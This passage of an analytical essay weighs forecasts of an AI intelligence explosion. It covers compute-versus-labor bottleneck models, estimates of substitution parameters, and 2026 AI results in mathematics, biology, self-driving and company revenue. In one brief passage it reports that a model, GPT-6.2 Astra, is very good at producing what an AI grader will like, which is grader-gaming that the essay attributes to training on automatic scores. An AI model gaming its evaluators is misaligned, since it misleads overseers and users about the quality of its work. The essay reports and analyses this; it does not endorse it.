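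The methods are also far from independent. At least three use the pace that METR measured, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's reasons for attributing most of that pace to AI are largely secret. The staff reports and the automation chart are separate evidence, but they come from Anthropic too. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Zvi quotes as support, also uses Anthropic's data. It projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Davidson's toy model assumes the main point in dispute, that progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

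So the agreement on 2027 deserves about as much weight as two or three partly separate findings about one company. It is still evidence, because the staff reports and the automation chart could have pointed to 2035. But agreement was a poor guide only three months earlier, when the group's three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder and its model then badly underestimated the speed-up.

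Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This forecast has less support than the dates in the table. The simple methods forecast only a Superhuman AI Researcher, and most of them put it in the second half of 2027. That would leave a few months at most for the AI to go from being the best AI researcher to being the best at law, medicine and all other white-collar work. The full model allows more time because it starts earlier, but its treatment of abilities outside AI research is its weakest part.

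### Whether chips would stop the acceleration

The most common objection to these models is that AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, because AI can multiply research labor much faster than companies can build chips.

The growth equation multiplies labor and compute together, a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. It implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), doesn't require this:

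research effort = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* and *C* both start at 1. If ρ is negative, the term with *L* shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so effort cannot exceed (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ). Tom Davidson, who now works at the research group Forethought, calculates this ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* using *a* = 0.5.

| ρ | Highest possible speed of software progress, relative to today |
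|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | About 100 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No ceiling |

Epoch AI has used a value of −0.4 for the parameter that measures how well research effort can substitute for computing power, which implies that extra effort alone could speed up software progress by at most about 6 times. Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 times to 100. Even a ceiling of 6 would allow several years of software progress in a single year, at least until ideas became much harder to find. A chip shortage could therefore rule out an intelligence explosion but still allow a few years of very fast progress.

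Current data can't show which formula is right, because the two give similar results so far. With ten times as much labor, research effort is multiplied by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and by 2.4 under the other formula if ρ is −0.4. METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's pace is much wider than that gap. With a hundred times as much labor, the multipliers are 10 and 3.9. That gap would be easy to see, but the forecast would already have been tested by then.

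In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily labor can replace compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, but each is of little use without the other if σ is below 1. In the notation of the growth equation, the condition for an explosion depends on σ as follows:

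| σ | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *k* > *b* |
| Exactly 1 | *ak* > *b* |
| Below 1 | *b* < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

They estimated σ from how much compute companies bought per researcher as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies bought much more, they could probably replace researchers with compute. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

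But models also got larger, so testing an idea at nearly full size took far more compute. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these large experiments a company could run instead of its compute. The cost of each one had risen faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

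The study's two versions therefore support opposite conclusions about an explosion. Neither is reliable, since the study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

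Their method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. That is doubtful because an AI company may be unable to hire another top researcher at any ordinary wage.

Whichever σ is right, labor can save some compute. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that large experiments take time and need scarce compute. They also said that AI could help design better experiments, remove subtle bugs and allocate computing power more sensibly. If a bug would ruin a week-long run, catching it beforehand frees a week of computing for other work. These savings must run out eventually, because some experiments will always be necessary.

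The disagreement is partly about how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the usual size, they can run many experiments on a fixed supply of chips. But some improvements appear only at full size, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer's advantage over older networks, and the supply of chips would still matter for finding those.

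*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* in effect sets *a* to 0, so that AI researchers add nothing, partly to simplify the mathematics. This assumption seems too strong if METR is even roughly right that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Tasks that only people can do

AI labor may also not grow in step with software quality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI can do only part of the research, a shortage of human labor could slow progress in algorithms. It also lists data and the computing power needed to run AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. If a smarter AI needs more computing power, a company may be able to run fewer copies of it on the same chips.

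Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If people must still do 10% of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest instantly, research can become at most ten times as fast. Cutting the human share to 5% raises the limit to twenty times, so automating the last few tasks adds much more speed than automating the same amount of work earlier on.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two numbers. One is how much more research AI gets out of each unit of compute when the technology improves by 1%. The other, μ, is the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If μ is 1, doubling the technology level cuts that share from 10% to 5%. If μ is 0.1, the share falls only to 9.3%, and the limit in the extreme case hardly changes.

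Cheaper AI labor and more capable AI labor therefore have different effects, but the growth equation combines them in a single *L*. Millions of cheap copies would be little help if they all lacked the judgment to choose a research problem. Measuring μ would help a great deal, and the automation charts that AI companies have begun to publish could eventually make that possible. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a lack of chips could still prevent an explosion that the model predicts.

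### The time it takes to train a model

A better training method improves AI only after someone uses it to train a model. If a full training run takes three months, the gap between generations can't keep halving from six months to three and then to six weeks. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026. Adding it made the forecast step to superintelligence somewhat slower and the fastest simulations less common.

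Companies can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing model with more reinforcement learning or by accepting a shorter training run. Training for one month instead of three cuts compute by a factor of three, and Epoch AI estimates that pretraining algorithms improve by about that factor each year. If AI produced that much improvement every few weeks, the shorter run would be worth it. Training time therefore limits how quickly one round of AI improvement can follow another, but the minimum is probably weeks or months, which is short enough for a forecast of 2028 to remain possible.

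Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, gives a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would make the move from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

### Forethought's case for an explosion

Forethought's main argument for an explosion depends on how quickly returns to AI research diminish. In a paper, it compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. If each doubling of research effort has led to two doublings of software quality, then once AI replaced the researchers, each improvement would add more research effort than the next one required. Forethought concludes that the first AI able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power.

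This comparison can mislead, because experiment compute grew at the same time. Suppose software quality doubled every year, the number of researchers every two years and experiment compute every six months. If researchers get all the credit, each doubling of their number produced two doublings of quality, which is enough for an explosion. If the same progress is credited equally to researchers and compute, total effort doubled 1.25 times a year, and each doubling produced only 0.8 doublings of quality. AI could increase only the labor half of that effort, so each doubling of labor would produce 0.4 doublings of quality, and the feedback loop would fade.

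Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden allow for these limits in a second paper from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

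These effects are large, but smaller than a reader might expect from a group known for taking the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the models of early 2026. That much progress might take AI from the level of the best researchers to superintelligence, but nobody knows how large that gap is. The estimates also start from the day AI can do all the research, so they are not evidence about when that day will come.

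### Which numbers anyone has measured

| Quantity | Best evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace at Anthropic | METR's estimate of about 2 times the old pace | Measured, partly from secret data |
| AI's boost to research labor | Staff reports of 12 times, and Cotra's calculation of about 10 | Weak, and the calculation depends on *a* |
| Weight of labor, *a* | Greenblatt's guess of 0.55, with 0.3 to 0.7 plausible | Informed guess |
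| Duplicated effort, *k* | Whitfill and Wu have yet to estimate it | None specific to leading AI companies |
| Ideas getting harder, *b* | Past growth of software compared with research effort | Indirect and mixed |
| Substitution of labor for compute, σ | 2.58 or −0.10 | Contradictory |
| Growth in research taste | TasteVal | Measured on small tasks |

Researchers have much better measurements of how fast AI is improving than of the parameters that determine whether that improvement will be self-reinforcing. In a 2024 survey of estimates cited by Whitfill and Wu, Erdil and two colleagues found that returns to research could be high enough for an explosion, but they urged caution because the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. A forecaster can get either column of the first table in this section using reasonable values for *a*, *k* and *b*.

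Companies can count the code they produce, but its estimated effect on research output depends heavily on the choice of formula. Kwa considered both Cobb-Douglas and CES for Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. With code weighted at one-third, the increase doubles research output under Cobb-Douglas but multiplies it by only 1.4 under CES if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomized trials, which could provide better evidence. An AI company could, for example, give some research teams twice as many chips and others twice as much AI assistance, then compare what each group discovers. No company has published such a trial.

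## Results in mathematics, science and the economy

No trial has shown how far AI can speed up its own development, but some of AI's other results are public and don't depend on a company's records. The answer to an unsolved mathematical problem can't be in a model's training text, and paying customers care more about useful work than benchmark scores. Such results are good evidence of real ability, although most of the striking ones come from mathematics.

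### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is at most roughly the square root of *x*.

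AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in a little over three months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt that still raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. For primes up to 10²⁴, the October result allows an error of around 10²¹ and the November result only around 10¹².

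IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI can carry out an approach at a superhuman level than that it can choose one.

OpenAI's model had less help. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber. The full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI has not released data on the failures (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds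 of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are still too hard.

The October results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. It says that telling puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that the standard approximate methods for many practical problems are the best possible, unless fast methods exist for all those other problems. For example, a method from the 1990s for splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number, and improving that guarantee even slightly is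 NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The best overall count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. Mathematicians or AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so the recent pace is more than 68 times the earlier average. The previous record for a whole year was four.

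The ranking is sensible because it reflects what mathematicians were already writing about, so the author could not pick the problems that AI happened to solve. It doesn't correct for effort, though, and AI companies have a strong incentive to aim at famous problems. The pace also can't last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are left. At the same rate, AI would solve them in about 13 months, and they are probably harder. When an ability crosses some threshold, a backlog that took a century to build up can clear quickly, and the speed of clearing it is weak evidence of how fast the ability is still growing.

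The results are not mainly lucky finds. A search program can sometimes disprove a conjecture by chancing on a counterexample, but only a fifth of AI's results on djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that the share in OpenAI's release was also close to a fifth, at 21%.

The mathematician Terence Tao predicted much of this in 2025, though it took about one year rather than the few he expected. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through hundreds or even tens of thousands of conjectures "in the next few years".

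### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge wrote his 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes the same statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted every step.

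None of this required anyone to understand the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said after its release that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia.

This kind of checking makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The rules also never change, and each problem statement contains everything the model needs.

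A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. On a volunteer site that opened on November 26, people's AI agents produced 2,616 accepted solutions within days. Some were valid proofs of questions that had been mistranslated into Lean, and many of the rest concerned minor facts about number sequences, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Formal checking still catches many errors. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers in its October release, all from the group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

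Mathematicians also do much that Lean can't score, such as deciding which questions are worth answering. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026), who uses AI heavily, reports that AI often does hours of work in minutes but has raised overall productivity by only about 50%, because it is still bad at other steps. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and the field stalls anyway.

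For now the practical effects are small. Multiplying two tables of *n* by *n* numbers takes about *n*³ steps by the school method, and most AI computing consists of such multiplications. OpenAI's model found a method whose number of steps grows only as *n*^2.25. It would take far fewer steps for large enough tables, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he is sure that some will follow once people understand the ideas. In *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes that he expects enormous consequences because all science rests on mathematics. But medicine relies on mathematics less than physics does, and medical research seldom depends on proving a new theorem.

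### Biology, medicine and driving

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in early October that the new system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

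Even if no one disputed the credit, the search would be only the first step. Japanese researchers noticed the first CRISPR sequence in 1987, but no experiment showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. Laboratories work faster now, but they still have to grow cells and observe what an enzyme does to them.

Drug trials are slower still. On September 9, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a lung-scarring treatment that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. A more effective drug could shorten this somewhat by reducing the number of patients needed. That number falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But lung scarring worsens over months, so doctors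 would still have to follow patients for that long to see whether a drug works, however intelligent the AI that found it.

Driverless cars face a similar problem. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death before its makers could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate is easier to measure, and Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

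The cars now give more than half a million rides a week, which is a real success in the physical world. But on November 11 California barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, when any human driver would have known to stay behind them.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive and predicts that AI will take over the deductive end first. Mathematics and theoretical computer science need only reasoning. Physics needs experiments to choose between equally consistent theories, and biology needs more experiments than physics does. The 2026 results fit this scale well.

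Software security falls somewhere in between. A researcher can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, and AI has helped people disclose many more flaws this year. But counting discoveries can greatly overstate their effect. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that databases of flaws that attackers use grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

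Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is misleading because there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents had to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

One round of tests can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. AI has improved very fast at some open-ended work, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which people judge. Other evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. Training on automatic scores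 could easily cause both.

It also matters whether work is open-ended or merely slow. Even a superintelligent AI that arrived tomorrow would have no newly approved drugs in 2027, so the lack of AI-designed cures is very weak evidence about AI's ability. Experts can judge a research paper in a few days, so if AI still can't write a good one, slow evaluation isn't the reason. The rejected papers are therefore stronger evidence than anything in medicine against forecasts of superintelligence within a few years.

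Kokotajlo replies that AI's other weaknesses will disappear once AI is doing the research. That is a good reply here too, because computers can measure the results of much AI research, such as a model's loss, the speed of its training code and the number of examples it needs to learn a new skill. Reducing the number of examples could make the biggest difference, because it could help AI improve at work that nobody can check quickly. Suppose a company has records of 500 past drug projects, far too few to train today's models to judge new ones. If AI found a training method that needed a hundredth as many examples, those 500 would be as useful as 50,000 are now.

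The reply is plausible, but it holds only if AI research is checkable enough, and the rejected papers suggest that some of it isn't. High scores on small-scale tests may also fail to carry over to other work. A method that learns new games quickly might not learn good judgment about drugs, and the company would need years of trials to find out. Better learning also can't replace facts that nobody has collected, so someone still has to run the experiment that shows what the new enzyme does.

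So skill at AI research could close much of the gap in judgment within a few years, but probably not the gap in results. Forecasts of superintelligence could come true with better judgment alone, while forecasts that AI will quickly cure most diseases also depend on the results.

### Revenue, adoption and profit

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, so customers evidently find the models useful. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at least 2.5-fold in about seven months, from less than about $40 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $100 billion a year in July 2026.

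Total revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output. If it kept growing nearly fivefold a year, it would reach $10 trillion, or about 8% of today's world output, in mid-2029. At threefold a year, it would get there in late 2030. Either would be an unprecedented transformation, but even the faster growth wouldn't look like one until around 2028. Revenue is also a loose measure of ability, because competition can drive down prices while the models improve.

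AI use is rising more gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

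Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness. If every company in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. A figure that stays at 37% would still be surprising if AI could already do most office work, because early adopters should earn more until their rivals catch up.

These figures are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Companies mostly use AI through products built on older models, and need time to rewrite procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. The most capable models may not be for sale.

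Adoption figures are much better evidence of how quickly a new ability changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society but depended on people to put them to use. Factory owners had access to electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s because they first had to rebuild plants that were arranged around a single steam engine.

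Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions set the pace, but in their newer essay they treat such delays as something institutions can reduce. When clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they ask whether simulations could replace some of the tests and how regulators could work faster. They also criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The usual objection is that a superintelligent AI would not have to wait for companies to adopt it, because it could found new ones, persuade regulators and design around any obstacle. This is more plausible for software, which an AI can build and sell with little help, than for power stations, factories and medicine, where even a brilliant newcomer needs permits, materials and time. A forecaster who expects a century of progress within a few years has to explain how each of those delays would shrink, and can't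 do that by citing a high score in mathematics.

### What the record would look like at different distances

The table gives rough expectations for the present, depending on how far away superintelligence is.

| Distance | Problems with checkable answers | Open-ended work that experts can judge quickly | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | AI ahead of the best people | AI close to the best people, or catching up within months | Revenue multiplying, though most firms may have changed little |
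| Five years | AI ahead of the best people in some fields | Large gains, but people still set the direction | Revenue multiplying, with slow and uneven adoption |
| Much further | Gains slowing as the easier problems run out | Little change between generations of models | Revenue leveling off as AI runs out of tasks it does well |

These results fit the bottom row of the table badly, because neither mathematics nor revenue shows signs of slowing yet, and AI performance on freelance work has also improved. Someone who still expects superintelligence to take many decades has to rely on an obstacle that these results don't bear on, such as a missing brain-like ability or the limits on chips and power.

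The present record fits the middle row best. AI solves many stated problems better than the best people do, but people still choose most of the research directions, and experts reject the papers AI writes alone. If superintelligence were one year away, those papers would probably be better by now. Suppose the chance of seeing such rejections were 30% if superintelligence were one year away and 80% if it were five years away. The rejections would then favor the five-year date over the one-year date by a factor of a little under three, which would weaken the one-year forecast significantly but fall far short of refuting it.

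Recent progress in mathematics shows why the one-year row remains possible. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that gold-medal performance at a contest for high-school students was a good baseline for what AI could do. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August and had helped to prove it by November. A forecast based on AI's record a year before the proof would have put it much too far away. Open-ended research could be at a similar point now, although it has no equivalent of Lean to drive such rapid improvement.

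Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If superintelligence is a year away, expert reviewers should start accepting AI-written papers within the next few rounds of tests. Evidence from new drugs and company profits would take much longer to show whether superintelligence is one year away or five.
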